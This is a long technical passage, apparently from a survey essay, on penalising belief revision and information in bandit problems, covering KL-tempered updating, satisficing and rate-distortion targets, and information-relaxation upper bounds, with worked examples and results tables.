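One argument for KL divergence starts from the idea that a rational agent changes its beliefs no more than the evidence requires. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) defines rational updating as choosing, among the beliefs consistent with the evidence, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the prior. Suppose an agent gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then learns that the third is false. Minimizing KL divergence gives the other two probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, which is also the Bayesian answer. Minimizing Euclidean distance would give 0.6 and 0.4. But according to *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), a whole family of divergences, not just KL, agrees with Bayes when the evidence rules possibilities out.

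McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, study agents that trade off a loss, such as poor fit, against a penalty for moving away from a starting distribution. They require that solving two unrelated problems together gives the same answers as solving them separately. The penalty for both must then be the sum of the separate penalties. Among f-divergences, a broad family of penalties that average a convex function of the ratio between new and old probabilities, only multiples of KL divergence meet this condition.

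Under the chi-squared divergence, another member of the family, the penalties for independent problems don't simply add. If the penalties for revising beliefs about two independent drugs are a and b separately, the penalty for revising both is a + b + ab. Results for one drug would then make the agent more reluctant to change its mind about the other. The argument doesn't cover arms that share a hidden cause, because they aren't separate problems. McAlinn and Takanashi say the same of time series with dependent observations and of networks whose members interact.

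The argument for KL divergence in the previous section assumed that a search costs the same whether it is done in one stage or two. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, show that with other f-divergences, splitting a decision into stages can reduce the total cost. Splitting never reduces the cost under KL divergence, so they suggest that KL may measure the part of the cost that no procedure can avoid.

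A tempered posterior is still not a Bayesian belief. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that a loss-based update agrees with Bayes' rule under some probability model only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. For one pull at λ = 2, the tempered likelihoods of success and failure are √θ and √(1−θ). They add up to 1 when θ is 0 or 1 but to 1.41 when θ is 0.5, and no rescaling that depends only on the result can make them add up to 1 for every θ. A Bayesian with the same uniform prior would therefore not arrive at the example's belief, Beta(5,2), under any other model of the arm's payoffs.

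For the arm that succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.2, however, the tempered likelihoods of success and failure have the same total whether the arm is good or bad. Dividing by that total gives success rates of 2/3 for a good arm and 1/3 for a bad one. An agent with λ = 2 therefore updates exactly like a Bayesian who thinks that a good arm succeeds two thirds of the time and a bad arm one third. An observer can't tell from the agent's beliefs alone whether it is penalized for revising them or thinks the results are less informative.

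When the tempered posterior has no Bayesian interpretation, McAlinn and Takanashi treat it as a randomised decision rule with the prior as its default. This suits Thompson sampling, which uses the posterior only to randomise. An agent could hold the Bayesian belief and still draw its samples from a wider distribution. The designer would then choose λ for good performance, since no probability model determines its value.

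### Error or economy?

An agent that under-reacts to evidence can lose payoff. After 8 successes in 10 pulls, a Bayesian prefers the arm in the table to one with a known payoff of 0.73. The agent with λ = 2 chooses the known arm, which lowers its expected payoff on the next pull by 0.02 according to the Bayesian's estimate. It also abandons its own plan, because before seeing any results it would have planned to choose the uncertain arm after 8 successes. *Conservative Updating* (2021) identifies this kind of dynamic inconsistency as a general consequence of conservative updating. In a classical Dutch book argument, a bookmaker who knows the agent's rule and sees the same evidence can guarantee the agent a loss by offering bets before and after the evidence.

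It is unclear what an agent saves by changing its beliefs less. To update a Beta belief, a Bayesian adds 1 to a count and a tempered agent adds 0.5, which is no easier. Hyland and Albarracin point to the energy that brains use and the social penalty for changing sides, but they concede that nobody knows how much the energy contributes. KL divergence also seems a poor measure of the social penalty. A doctor who goes from 49% to 51% sure that a new drug is better may have to change what they prescribe, though the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. Going from 51% to 90% produces a divergence about 440 times as large without changing the prescription.

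A different defence is that under-reaction is the safer mistake. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) consider a weaker bookmaker, who knows the agent's rule but doesn't see the evidence. An agent that over-reacts can lose an unlimited amount to this bookmaker, but one that under-reacts can't be made to lose on average. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) adds that information never leaves an under-reacting agent worse off than no information, although the agent may fail to benefit from better information. In these results, an agent under-reacts if its belief is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. A tempered belief always fits this definition when there are two possibilities, but the tempered belief Beta(5,2) is not a weighted average of the prior Beta(1,1) and the posterior Beta(9,3), so the results don't cover it.

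Cautious updating may also help when the agent's model is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports simulations in which the noise varied but was modelled as constant. As the data accumulated, the Bayesian posterior shifted towards ever more complicated models. Tempering, with its strength learned from the data, gave much better results.

Tempering doesn't always solve the problem. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) considers an agent with a finite list of hypotheses, all of them wrong. Suppose an arm succeeds two thirds of the time, but the agent considers only rates of 3/4 and 1/4. A Bayesian agent and a tempered agent both become certain of 3/4, the tempered one more slowly. The paper gets a better result from a rule that averages the old belief with the Bayesian update and gives the update less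 and less weight. An agent using this rule ends up assigning probability 5/6 to the higher rate, so it correctly predicts success with probability two thirds. If another arm were known to succeed 70% of the time, this agent would correctly prefer it, while the other two would prefer the worse arm. Under-reaction alone is therefore not enough, and a KL penalty does not produce the averaging rule that helps here.

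An agent may also discount evidence because it doubts the source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models an agent that uses Bayes' rule but allows that the information may not come from the process it was told about. Such an agent can under-react without any penalty on revision, and its behaviour differs testably from tempering. Suppose a side effect is four times as likely with a bad drug as with a good one. Tempering depends only on this ratio, so the agent reacts equally whether the rates are 40% and 10% or 0.4% and 0.1%. Suppose another agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the record is faulty, in which case it shows the side effect half the time. A reported side effect multiplies this agent's odds that the drug is bad by 2.9 in the first case but by only 1.05 in the second, where the report is more likely to come from a faulty record. Noor and Yang cite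 a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer changed people's average beliefs, which a fixed penalty on revision can't explain.

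## Setting out to learn less

A penalty on observations, actions or beliefs makes pursuing the best arm less rewarding, but the agent's goal is still to find it. The agent could instead settle for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) applies this idea to bandits by replacing the best arm as the learning target with one that is nearly as good and much easier to find.

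### Too many arms to find the best

In their first example, each of K arms pays a fixed amount drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so one pull reveals an arm's payoff exactly. After t pulls, the probability that the agent has pulled the best arm is at most t/K. With a million arms and a thousand pulls, that is 1 in 1,000. But one arm in ten pays at least 0.9, so an agent that keeps trying new arms finds one of these after ten pulls on average.

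Thompson sampling does badly when there are far more arms than pulls. Some untested arm is then almost certainly better than every arm the agent has tried, so the agent pulls a new arm every time, even after finding one that gives a reward of 0.99. Its average reward stays at 0.5.

Satisficing Thompson sampling differs from Thompson sampling only in how the agent chooses an arm. The agent samples values for the arms it has already tried and, among those whose sampled value reaches a set level, pulls the one it tried earliest. If no value reaches the level, it tries a new arm. Suppose the payoffs are successes and failures, the level is 0.7, and the agent has tried only one arm, which succeeded in 8 of 10 pulls. With a uniform prior, the sampled value has about a 69% chance of reaching 0.7, in which case the agent pulls that arm again. Otherwise it tries a new one.

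With unlimited arms and fixed payoffs, ordinary Thompson sampling has a discounted regret of 1/(2(1−δ)), which is 50 at δ = 0.99. Russo and Van Roy prove that an agent that accepts any arm within √(1−δ) of the maximum has a regret of at most 1/√(1−δ). At δ = 0.99, this agent accepts any arm within 0.1 of the maximum, the bound on its regret is 10, and its exact regret is 9.13.

The optimal policy also settles for less than the best arm. Solving the Bellman equation for this example shows that the agent should keep the first arm with a payoff of at least 1/(1 + √(1−δ)), or 0.909, which gives a regret of 9.09. An agent that can plan ahead doesn't need a lower aim, because it can work out when further search isn't worth the lost payoff. A lower aim is a substitute for planning that takes less computation, and in this example its regret is very close to the optimal policy's.

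Russo and Van Roy also ran simulations with 250 arms and a tolerance of 0.05. In the early periods, the satisficing agent's regret per pull fell much faster than the ordinary agent's, with or without noise in the payoffs. In another simulation, a website chose among 400 advertisements whose revenue depended partly on two shared features. Over the first 50 displays, average revenue per display was 1.21 for the satisficing agent, 0.79 for a satisficing agent that ignored the shared features, and 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

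### Why an easier target lowers regret

Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the arms and Ã for the target arm. The mutual information I(Ã; θ) is the amount the agent has to learn about θ to identify its target. If the target pays L less than the best arm on average, Russo and Van Roy's bound is

regret ≤ L/(1−δ) + √( Γ I(Ã; θ) / (1−δ²) ).

Here Γ is a discounted average of the information ratio, which is the squared loss in payoff on each pull, relative to the target, divided by the information gained about the target. The loss on each pull is therefore the square root of the product of the ratio and the information gained. The total information gained about the target over all pulls can't exceed I(Ã; θ), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the second term.

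If the target is the best of K arms and each arm is equally likely to be the best, L is 0 and the information needed is log K, which grows without limit as K increases. Identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the maximum takes only 4.7 bits, however many arms there are.

They show that with unlimited arms and noisy payoffs, regret relative to the target grows as √(1/(f(1−δ))), up to logarithmic factors, where f is the fraction of arms that are good enough. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, but the bound seems pessimistic for easier problems. With a uniform prior, it gives total regret of order (1−δ)^(−2/3), while their simulations suggest (1−δ)^(−1/2).

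Sometimes the easier target is needed only in the proof. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) describes a result by Dong and Van Roy for linear bandits with d unknown coefficients. They used an easier target to show that ordinary Thompson sampling has regret of order d√(T log T) over T pulls, even with a very large number of arms. The agent still aims for the best arm, and succeeds because each pull gives it information about the other arms. Having the agent aim for an easier target is most useful when the arms have little in common.

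### The least information a good choice needs

Any target involves a compromise between information and payoff. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed for data compression, describes the best available compromise. For example, a photograph takes fewer bits to store if some blurring is acceptable. The rate is the number of bits kept, the distortion is the loss of quality, and the rate-distortion function gives the lowest possible rate for each limit on expected distortion.

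Russo and Van Roy replace the photograph with the facts about the arms, the blurred copy with a choice of arm, and the blurring with lost payoff:

R(L) = min I(Ã; θ), subject to an expected loss of at most L.

The minimum is over all rules that give each arm a probability for each possible θ. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) calls this kind of function the rate-regret function.

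In the running example, one arm is known to give a reward of 0.5, and the other succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. Choosing the wrong arm loses 0.3. The agent needs 1 bit of information to choose correctly every time. If one mistake in ten is acceptable, the expected loss is 0.03 and the agent needs only 0.531 bits. At an expected loss of 0.15 it needs none, because it can achieve that by guessing.

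At least one other target takes less information than the first arm that is good enough. The table shows the calculation for a very large number of arms with fixed payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Target | Expected loss | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| The best of a million arms | 0 | 19.9 bits |
| The first arm that pays at least 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.7 bits |
| A random arm among those that pay at least 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.3 bits |
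| The rate-distortion minimum | 0.05 | 2.9 bits |

A target that takes fewer bits to specify isn't always easier to learn by pulling arms. An agent that aims for a random good arm keeps trying new arms, as ordinary Thompson sampling does, because any good arm it has found is almost certainly not the one that a random draw would select. Aiming for the first good arm takes 1.4 bits more but gives the agent a reason to stay with that arm once it finds it. The general problem, Russo and Van Roy explain, is that some bits in a bandit are much harder to discover than others, whereas in communication all bits are equally hard to send. The rate-distortion function leaves out this difference, which is why their bound also includes Γ.

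### A target that moves with the evidence

With a fixed target, the designer has to know in advance what counts as good enough. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent compute its own target before every pull. It looks for the target that minimises

I(Ã; θ) + β E[(payoff of the best arm − payoff of Ã)²],

using its current beliefs about θ. The designer sets only β, which determines how much a loss of payoff matters compared with information. The algorithm works as follows:

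1. The agent draws a number of possible versions of θ from its posterior (64 in the experiments).
2. For each version, it calculates the squared loss from each arm. It starts by giving every arm the same target probability in every version.
3. It averages these probabilities over the versions to get an overall probability q(a) for each arm.
4. In each version, it resets arm a's target probability in proportion to q(a)e^(−β × squared loss), then returns to step 3. It repeats this until the result barely changes, or up to 100 times.
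5. It picks one version at random, draws an arm from that version's target probabilities and pulls it.
6. It updates its posterior with the payoff and starts again.

Steps 3 and 4 are the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which has been a standard way to compute rate-distortion functions since 1972. As β grows, the target becomes the best arm in each version, and the agent follows ordinary Thompson sampling.

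Recomputing the target removes the difficulty with the random good arm. Suppose the agent minimises plain loss plus 0.05 per nat, and has found an arm with reward v. Keeping that arm requires no more information and gives a loss of 1 − v. The best target among the untested arms has an expected loss of 0.05 and requires 2.0 nats, for a total of 0.15. The agent therefore settles once it finds an arm with a reward of at least 0.85. With a penalty of about 0.025 per nat, it would settle at 0.909, the optimal level for δ = 0.99, so in this example the penalty has the same effect as impatience.

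A moving target might seem to let the agent waste effort on one target after another. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that it doesn't. Whatever the agent learns about its current target lowers the expected value of the objective by the same amount, and a change of target can only lower it further. The information it gathers about all its successive targets therefore never exceeds the information needed to identify the best arm. With β = (1+δ)/((1−δ)Γ), where Γ is now an upper limit on the information ratio, regret is at most

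2√( Γ I(Ã; θ) / (1−δ²) ) + 2ε/(1−δ)

for every fixed target Ã, where ε is the root-mean-square loss from that target. The agent therefore gets a guarantee based on whichever target makes the bound smallest, although nobody has to name it. The right β rises with patience. With ten arms and payoffs between 0 and 1, Γ can be 5, so β is 3.8 at δ = 0.9 and 39.8 at δ = 0.99.

In their experiments, with up to 250 independent arms, low values of β gave results close to random choice and high values gave results close to Thompson sampling. With some values in between, the algorithm found the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. Their explanation is that a target that allows small errors can still identify the best arm, as long as those errors are smaller than the gap between the best arm and the next. They also tried resetting β before each pull, using an estimate of the regret incurred per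 bit of information at that point. This helped considerably when each payoff was a success or a failure, but only slightly when payoffs were normally distributed.

### From a limit to a price

In the mathematics, β is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for replacing a limit with a charge. Minimising information subject to a limit on expected loss gives the same target as minimising expected loss plus λ times the information, for a suitable λ. In the running example, allowing one mistake in ten is equivalent to a price of about 0.095 per bit. (Since Arumugam and Van Roy square the loss, their 1/β is a price in squared payoff.)

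*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) puts the information penalty directly into the agent's objective. The agent maximises expected payoff minus λ times the information that connects its beliefs about the environment to its action. The solution has the same formula as rational inattention to a single choice, but the agent can't observe the true θ directly. It applies the formula to values of θ drawn from its beliefs, and it still learns about the true θ only by pulling arms.

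The penalty therefore depends on the information that the target requires, not on everything the agent observes. With λ = 0.3 per nat in the running example, the target at even odds is an arm that is right 73.1% of the time. If the uncertain arm succeeds on its first pull, the agent becomes 80% sure that the arm is good, which is more than the target requires. The new target is to pull that arm, which requires no further information. The next pull still yields 0.182 bits, which the agent uses to update its beliefs without penalty. The earlier agent, which was penalized for everything it observed, would have been penalized for those bits too.

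If the first pull fails, the agent's belief falls to 0.2. Its new target is to pull the known arm every time, so it never returns to the uncertain one. An agent that starts at even odds has a 1 in 4 chance of abandoning a good arm this way. Ordinary Thompson sampling would still pull the uncertain arm 20% of the time and never abandon it permanently. Aiming to learn less can therefore cause the same irreversible mistakes as charging for observations.

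Arumugam and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ with three arms whose expected payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When λ was below 0.1 per nat, the agent behaved like a Thompson sampler. As λ rose from 0.1 to 10, the agent stopped choosing the worst-looking arm, then the middle one, until it always chose the arm with the highest expected payoff. As λ rose above 10, its choices became increasingly random.

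This last result can't be optimal for the problem as stated. Always pulling the best-looking arm requires no information about θ, so it incurs no penalty, and it earns a higher average reward than choosing at random. The randomness probably comes from the Blahut–Arimoto calculation, which starts with equal probabilities and changes them very slowly when λ is large. After n iterations, the probabilities are close to those of a softmax rule with a penalty weight of λ/n, which fits the pattern in the results. The same effect may account for some of the poor performance at low β in both papers.

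In further experiments with 10 arms, targets at lower β needed less information at the start, and the amount still needed fell faster. With 1,000 arms, the computed targets also gave a better trade-off between information and loss than choosing an arm within a fixed tolerance of the best.

A designer may instead know how much information the agent can use, but not what loss to accept. For K arms, T pulls and a capacity of R nats, Arumugam and colleagues give the bound

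regret ≤ √(KTR/2) + T√V(R),

where V(R) is the lowest expected squared loss that the agent can achieve with R nats. A larger capacity raises the first term, because a more precise target takes longer to learn, and lowers the second, because the target is closer to the best arm.

### Exchanging bits for regret

In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) show that with K arms, T pulls and at most R bits of information about the best arm, an agent's worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT log K / R). When R is log K, enough to identify the best of K equally likely arms, this is the usual √(KT). The bound doubles with a quarter as many bits, and with no information, regret grows in proportion to T.

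This bound falls as R rises, unlike the first term in the bound of Arumugam and colleagues. The two results are consistent because they define R differently. For Arumugam and colleagues, R is the information the agent needs for its target, and needing more makes the task longer. For Shufaro and colleagues, R is the information the agent has gathered, and having more improves its choices.

They also prove that Thompson sampling, when its observations carry R bits about the best arm, has regret of at most order log K √(KT/R). This upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log K), so the exchange rate between bits and regret is known only approximately. They suggest using this rate to estimate how much outside information a newcomer would need to catch up with an agent that has learned from its own mistakes. The estimate assumes that outside information is equally available whatever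 the agent has done before, which they acknowledge may be false.

In a simulation with eight arms, one arm succeeded 55% of the time and each of the others 45%. Of the three algorithms compared, those that gathered information faster also had less regret.

Their other experiment is about when to ask for more information. An agent answers 200 multiple-choice questions and earns 1 for each correct answer. It sees a small language model's answer for free, and can consult a larger model at a charge of 0.1. Their rule uses the small model's probabilities for the four answers to estimate how many bits the larger one could add, and consults it when the estimate is high enough. (The paper measures this by how far the probabilities are from uniform, but that distance is greatest when the small model is already confident. The argument calls for the remaining uncertainty, which is 2 bits minus that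 distance.)

The table gives the regret with Gemma 2B as the small model and Mixtral 8x7B as the large one, both long since overtaken.

| Questions sent to the larger model | Chosen by bits | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 44.5 |
| 70% | 32 | 35.6 |
| 90% | 26 | 27 |

Choosing by bits was better each time, although the advantage shrank as consultations became more frequent. Shufaro and colleagues describe the opposite trend, but these figures don't support it. An agent that consulted the larger model on every question had a regret of only 22, even with the charge applied each time. With this charge, the rule was useful only if something else limited the number of consultations.

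### Does computing the target cost more than it saves?

An easier target saves pulls, but finding the best one takes computation. With 64 versions of θ, 250 arms and 100 rounds of calculation, Arumugam and Van Roy's agent recalculates 1.6 million probabilities before a single pull. An ordinary Thompson sampler draws 250 values and picks the largest. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the method is practical only for a finite and fairly small number of actions. They extend the theory to reinforcement learning problems where actions have delayed consequences, but report no experiments there because the computation is too demanding. An easier target is therefore hardest to compute in the problems with the most to learn, where it would help most.

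Whether this matters depends on what the charge represents. If each pull is a patient in a clinical trial, a few million calculations are worth doing to reach a good treatment sooner. But Arumugam and colleagues also present the charge as a cost of thinking. That interpretation faces the same objection as rational inattention and the free-energy rule, because the agent must solve an extra problem in order to think less. Their agent also performs perfect Bayesian inference, which the charge does not cover.

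They defend the assumption that inference is free with evidence that acting on information can be harder than acquiring it. In one study, mice could be trained to respond to differences in the angle of a stimulus only down to 20 or 30 degrees, but in another study, recordings from visual areas of the mouse brain showed sensitivity to differences of 0.37 degrees. This supports the idea of a bottleneck between belief and action, but it doesn't show that brains compute the best target for getting through it.

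A fixed target avoids most of the computation, since satisficing Thompson sampling then needs little more than ordinary Thompson sampling. But if the designer sets a target that no arm can reach, the agent may search forever. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) presents an algorithm for radio transmitters that avoids this by switching to Thompson sampling when it isn't meeting its target. Even if the target is out of reach, the algorithm's ordinary regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of time, and the designer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the target is achievable.

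## Penalising only the use of future information

Most of the penalties described so far change the agent's objective. On the standard Bayesian view this is unnecessary, because the Bellman equation already includes the correct value of information. In the two-pull example, the known arm pays 0.5 and the agent is 45% sure the uncertain arm is good. The uncertain arm's expected payoff is 0.47, so trying it first gives up 0.03, but it raises the average value of the second pull from 0.5 to 0.575. The information is therefore worth 0.075, in the same units as the payoffs, and exploring gains 0.045 overall.

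A separate charge for information would then make the agent give up payoff for no reason, and a bonus would be at best a shortcut to the same optimum. But the Bellman equation is usually too large to solve, so operations researchers apply a penalty to an imaginary agent that can see the future, and use the result to estimate how well a real agent could do.

### Charging a clairvoyant

The method grew out of the pricing of American options, which the holder may exercise at any time before they expire. A holder who could foresee the share price would exercise at the most profitable moment, so the option's value to that holder is an upper limit on its true value. This limit is too high to be much use, and in the early 2000s Rogers, and separately Haugh and Kogan, lowered it by penalising the holder for using foresight. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown,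 Smith and Sun, 2010) extended the idea to dynamic programmes in general. It calls foresight an information relaxation, because it relaxes the rule that a decision may depend only on what the agent knows at the time.

In a bandit, the imaginary agent, or clairvoyant, sees the payoff that every future pull of every arm would give. It then picks the sequence of pulls with the highest total payoff after subtracting a penalty that depends on the sequence and the payoffs. The penalty for each pull must average zero given what a real agent would know before that pull. The penalty can therefore raise or lower the total for an agent without foresight, but it has no effect on average.

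Let r(a) be the total payoff from a sequence of pulls a, and z(a) the total charge. For any policy π without foresight, E[z(π)] = 0, and so

E[r(π)] = E[r(π) − z(π)] ≤ E[max over a of { r(a) − z(a) }].

The inequality holds because, whatever the payoffs turn out to be, the clairvoyant could have picked the same sequence of pulls as the policy. It holds for every policy without foresight, including the best one, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the optimal value V.

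The proof doesn't require independent arms, an infinite horizon or constant discounting, all of which matter for the Gittins index. The bound is also easy to estimate, because the clairvoyant's problem contains no uncertainty once the payoffs are fixed. A computer can draw many possible futures, find the best sequence of choices in each and average the results.

### The charge that makes the bound exact

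With no charge, the bound is often far too high. In the example it is 1.39, while the optimal value is 1.045. At the other extreme, one charge removes the whole benefit of foresight. Suppose the agent has belief b, pulls arm a, receives y and moves to belief b′. The ideal charge for that pull is

z = [y − r(b, a)] + [V(b′) − E V(b′)],

where V counts only the pulls that are left. The first bracket is the luck in the payoff. The second is the luck in what the payoff reveals, measured by its effect on the value of the remaining pulls. Both average zero for an agent that can't see y in advance.

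The proof works backwards from the last pull. There the clairvoyant receives y − z = r(b, a), the arm's ordinary expected payoff, so it does best by pulling the arm with the highest one, as a real agent would. Now suppose that from the next pull onwards the clairvoyant can get exactly V(b′). Pulling arm a today then gives it

y − z + V(b′) = r(b, a) + E V(b′),

which is the expression inside the Bellman equation. The foreseen payoff has dropped out. The clairvoyant therefore makes the same choice as the optimal agent and gets the same value, V(b), in every possible future.

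In the example, the second pull is worth 0.660 after a success, 0.5 after a failure and 0.575 on average. If a clairvoyant foresees a success and pulls the uncertain arm, it receives 1. The penalty subtracts 0.53 for the lucky payoff and 0.085 because the second pull is now worth more than average. Adding the 0.660 from the second pull brings the total to 1.045. If the clairvoyant foresees a failure and pulls the uncertain arm, it receives nothing. The penalty is then negative, which adds 0.47 and 0.075, and the second pull, on the known arm, adds 0.5, so the total is again 1.045.

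A bound can also be exact without helping to identify the best policy. *Lecture 13*, from a set of course notes by Jiang, El Shar and Lai (2018), proves exactness in two lines with a different charge, the whole payoff minus V. The notes require only that the average charge to a real agent isn't positive. This charge leaves the clairvoyant with V whichever arms it pulls, so its choices carry no information about the best policy. The pull-by-pull charge is more useful because it makes the clairvoyant prefer the optimal arm.

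Both charges require V, but as Brown and Smith (2022) point out in a review also titled *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, nobody who knew V would need a bound on it. In practice, people use an approximation instead. Any approximation gives a valid bound, because subtracting the approximation's expected value makes the charge average zero, and a better approximation usually gives a tighter bound.

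### From Thompson sampling to the optimal policy

A real agent can't see the future, but it can make one up. Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, turn each charge into a bandit policy in this way:

1. The agent draws the arms' unknown parameters from its posterior, then draws a payoff for every future pull.
2. It finds the best sequence of pulls for that imagined future, after the charge.
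3. It makes the first pull in the sequence and discards the rest.
4. It updates its belief with the actual payoff and starts again.

They study five charges, which differ in how much of the benefit of foresight they remove.

The simplest penalty replaces each payoff with the arm's true mean. This removes the luck of individual payoffs, but the clairvoyant still knows which arm is best and pulls it every time. When the agent applies this penalty to an imagined future, it pulls the arm that is best under its sampled parameters, which is Thompson sampling. The corresponding upper bound is the expected payoff of always pulling the best arm, the usual benchmark for regret. Ordinary regret therefore compares the agent with a clairvoyant that keeps much of its advantage, so even the optimal policy has some regret.

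The next penalty, IRS.FH, takes the length of the problem into account. Knowing an arm's true mean is like having seen infinitely many results from it, but an agent with T pulls left can see at most T − 1 more before its last choice. Under IRS.FH, the clairvoyant therefore values each arm at the mean it would estimate after T − 1 more results from that arm. On the last pull T − 1 is zero, so the agent takes the arm with the highest expected payoff, whereas Thompson sampling would still explore even though the information would no longer be useful.

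Under IRS.V-Zero, the clairvoyant receives the payoff a real agent would expect from the arm just before pulling it, given the earlier results. It can no longer collect a high payoff before those results justify expecting one, but it still foresees how its estimates will change. IRS.V-EMax also penalises this foresight, using the same form as the ideal penalty but with the Thompson sampling bound in place of V. The fifth penalty is the ideal one itself, which gives the Bayes-optimal policy.

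The table applies all of them to the two-pull example.

| Charge | Upper bound | Expected payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.390 | – |
| Thompson sampling | 1.270 | 0.997 |
| IRS.FH | 1.150 | 1.021 |
| IRS.V-Zero | 1.061 | 1.021 |
| IRS.V-EMax | 1.045 | 1.045 |
| Ideal | 1.045 | 1.045 |

Thompson sampling does slightly worse than pulling the known arm twice, because it sometimes explores on the last pull, when the information can no longer be used. The next two policies choose correctly on the last pull, but they start with the uncertain arm only 47% of the time, because the agent tries it only if it imagines a success. But the arm is worth trying because the agent doesn't know whether it will succeed. IRS.V-EMax removes the benefit of basing the choice on the imagined result, so the agent always tries the uncertain arm first, which is the right choice.

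### What the extra computation buys

Min and colleagues tested the policies on 20,000 simulated problems with two arms, uniform priors and 200 pulls. Problems this small allow a numerical solution of the Bellman equation, so the optimum is known.

| Policy | Regret | Upper bound on total payoff | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.45 | 133.22 | 0.017 seconds |
| IRS.FH | 3.17 | 133.13 | 0.037 seconds |
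| IRS.V-Zero | 2.87 | 132.32 | 0.53 seconds |
| IRS.V-EMax | 2.70 | 131.79 | 29.5 seconds |
| Optimal policy | 2.24 | 131.09 | – |

Each step improves both the policy and the bound, but there was little to gain, since Thompson sampling falls short of the optimum by only 1.21 successes out of about 131. (The paper's text gives the difference as 1.5, which doesn't match its figures.) IRS.V-EMax closes about 60% of that gap but takes some 1,700 times as long. An existing method, the optimistic Gittins index, had a regret of 2.43 and took about a quarter of a second, so the new policies were not the best use of computing time on this problem. Min and colleagues' own index policy, which applies the IRS.V-EMax penalty to one arm at a time, did better, with a regret of 2.29. It provides no upper bound, and they can't fully explain why it beats IRS.V-EMax.

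The gains were larger when some arms were much harder to learn about than others. In another simulation, five arms had normally distributed payoffs, with noise standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 10. One pull estimates the mean of the least noisy arm to within about 0.1, but the noisiest arm would need 10,000 pulls for the same precision, and the agent had only 500 in total. Thompson sampling ignores this difference by acting as if every mean were known exactly. Its regret was 122, against 103 for IRS.FH, 90 for IRS.V-Zero and 72 for a variant of the index policy. The optimistic Gittins index did badly this time, with a regret of 152.

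The bounds are most useful for problems like this one, where nobody could calculate the optimal policy. The IRS.V-Zero bound implies that no policy without foresight can have a regret below about 38. The best policy tested had a regret of 72 in simulation, so the optimal regret lies between the two. That policy earns 88% of the maximum under the usual benchmark, which seems to leave a lot of room for improvement, but 94% under the tighter bound. Min and colleagues suggest using the gap between a policy's performance and the bound to decide whether a better policy is worth looking for.

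The observed improvements are only partly proven. The bounds are proven to tighten from Thompson sampling to IRS.FH to IRS.V-Zero, but the policies' actual payoffs are not proven to improve in the same order. For success-or-failure payoffs, the proven limits on how far the three policies fall short of their own bounds all grow as √(KT log T), with K arms and T pulls, and differ only in their constants. Thompson sampling's shortfall already grows at the best possible rate, so no refinement can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the long run.

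Computing time also limits how far along the sequence an agent can go. The computation for one IRS.V-EMax decision grows as KT^K, so Min and colleagues had to leave it out when there were ten arms. Penalties that need less computation are easier to extend, for example to delayed payoffs. *Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) adapts the method to arms that use up different amounts of a fixed budget.

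### Why the optimum stays where it was

A penalty on foresight leaves the best policy for the real problem unchanged, whereas a penalty on learning can change it. In the two-pull example, the optimal agent tries the uncertain arm first whenever its belief is above 0.40. A penalty on foresight cannot move this threshold, because a real agent's penalties average zero whatever it does. An unavoidable penalty on each bit learned does move it. At about 0.24 per bit, an agent with a starting belief of 0.45 would choose the known arm and give up 0.045 in expected payoff.

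Jiang and colleagues give a general way to construct a valid charge for foresight, which is to take any quantity that depends on the pulls and their results and subtract the average that a real agent would expect. If the quantity is λ times the fall in the entropy of the agent's belief, the charge for the arm in the example is positive when a result teaches the agent more than expected and negative when it teaches less. The part subtracted, λ times the expected fall in entropy, is exactly what an agent is charged when learning is penalised. The best policy therefore changes because of this average, not because the penalty uses entropy.

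People who penalise learning can reply that the standard optimum is optimal only if observing and calculating carry no penalty. The simulations support the point about calculation. IRS.V-EMax gains 0.75 more successes than Thompson sampling but takes 29.5 seconds of computing, so Thompson sampling is the better choice if the penalty for each second is at least 0.03 successes. A penalty per bit would not reveal this advantage, because both policies observe one payoff per pull and differ in how much they calculate.

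The reply is stronger when it concerns attention. If reading a patient's test results takes a doctor ten minutes, those minutes are as real as any payoff, and leaving them out gives the wrong optimum. A defender of the standard view can accept this and subtract a penalty for the effort of reading from the payoff. The Bellman equation then has a new solution, which a clairvoyant can be used to bound. Whether the effort actually rises with the number of bits is still in dispute. The effort of calculation is harder to include in the payoff, because including it would start the regress that Ortega and colleagues describe for meta-reasoning.

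## The case for rewarding information instead

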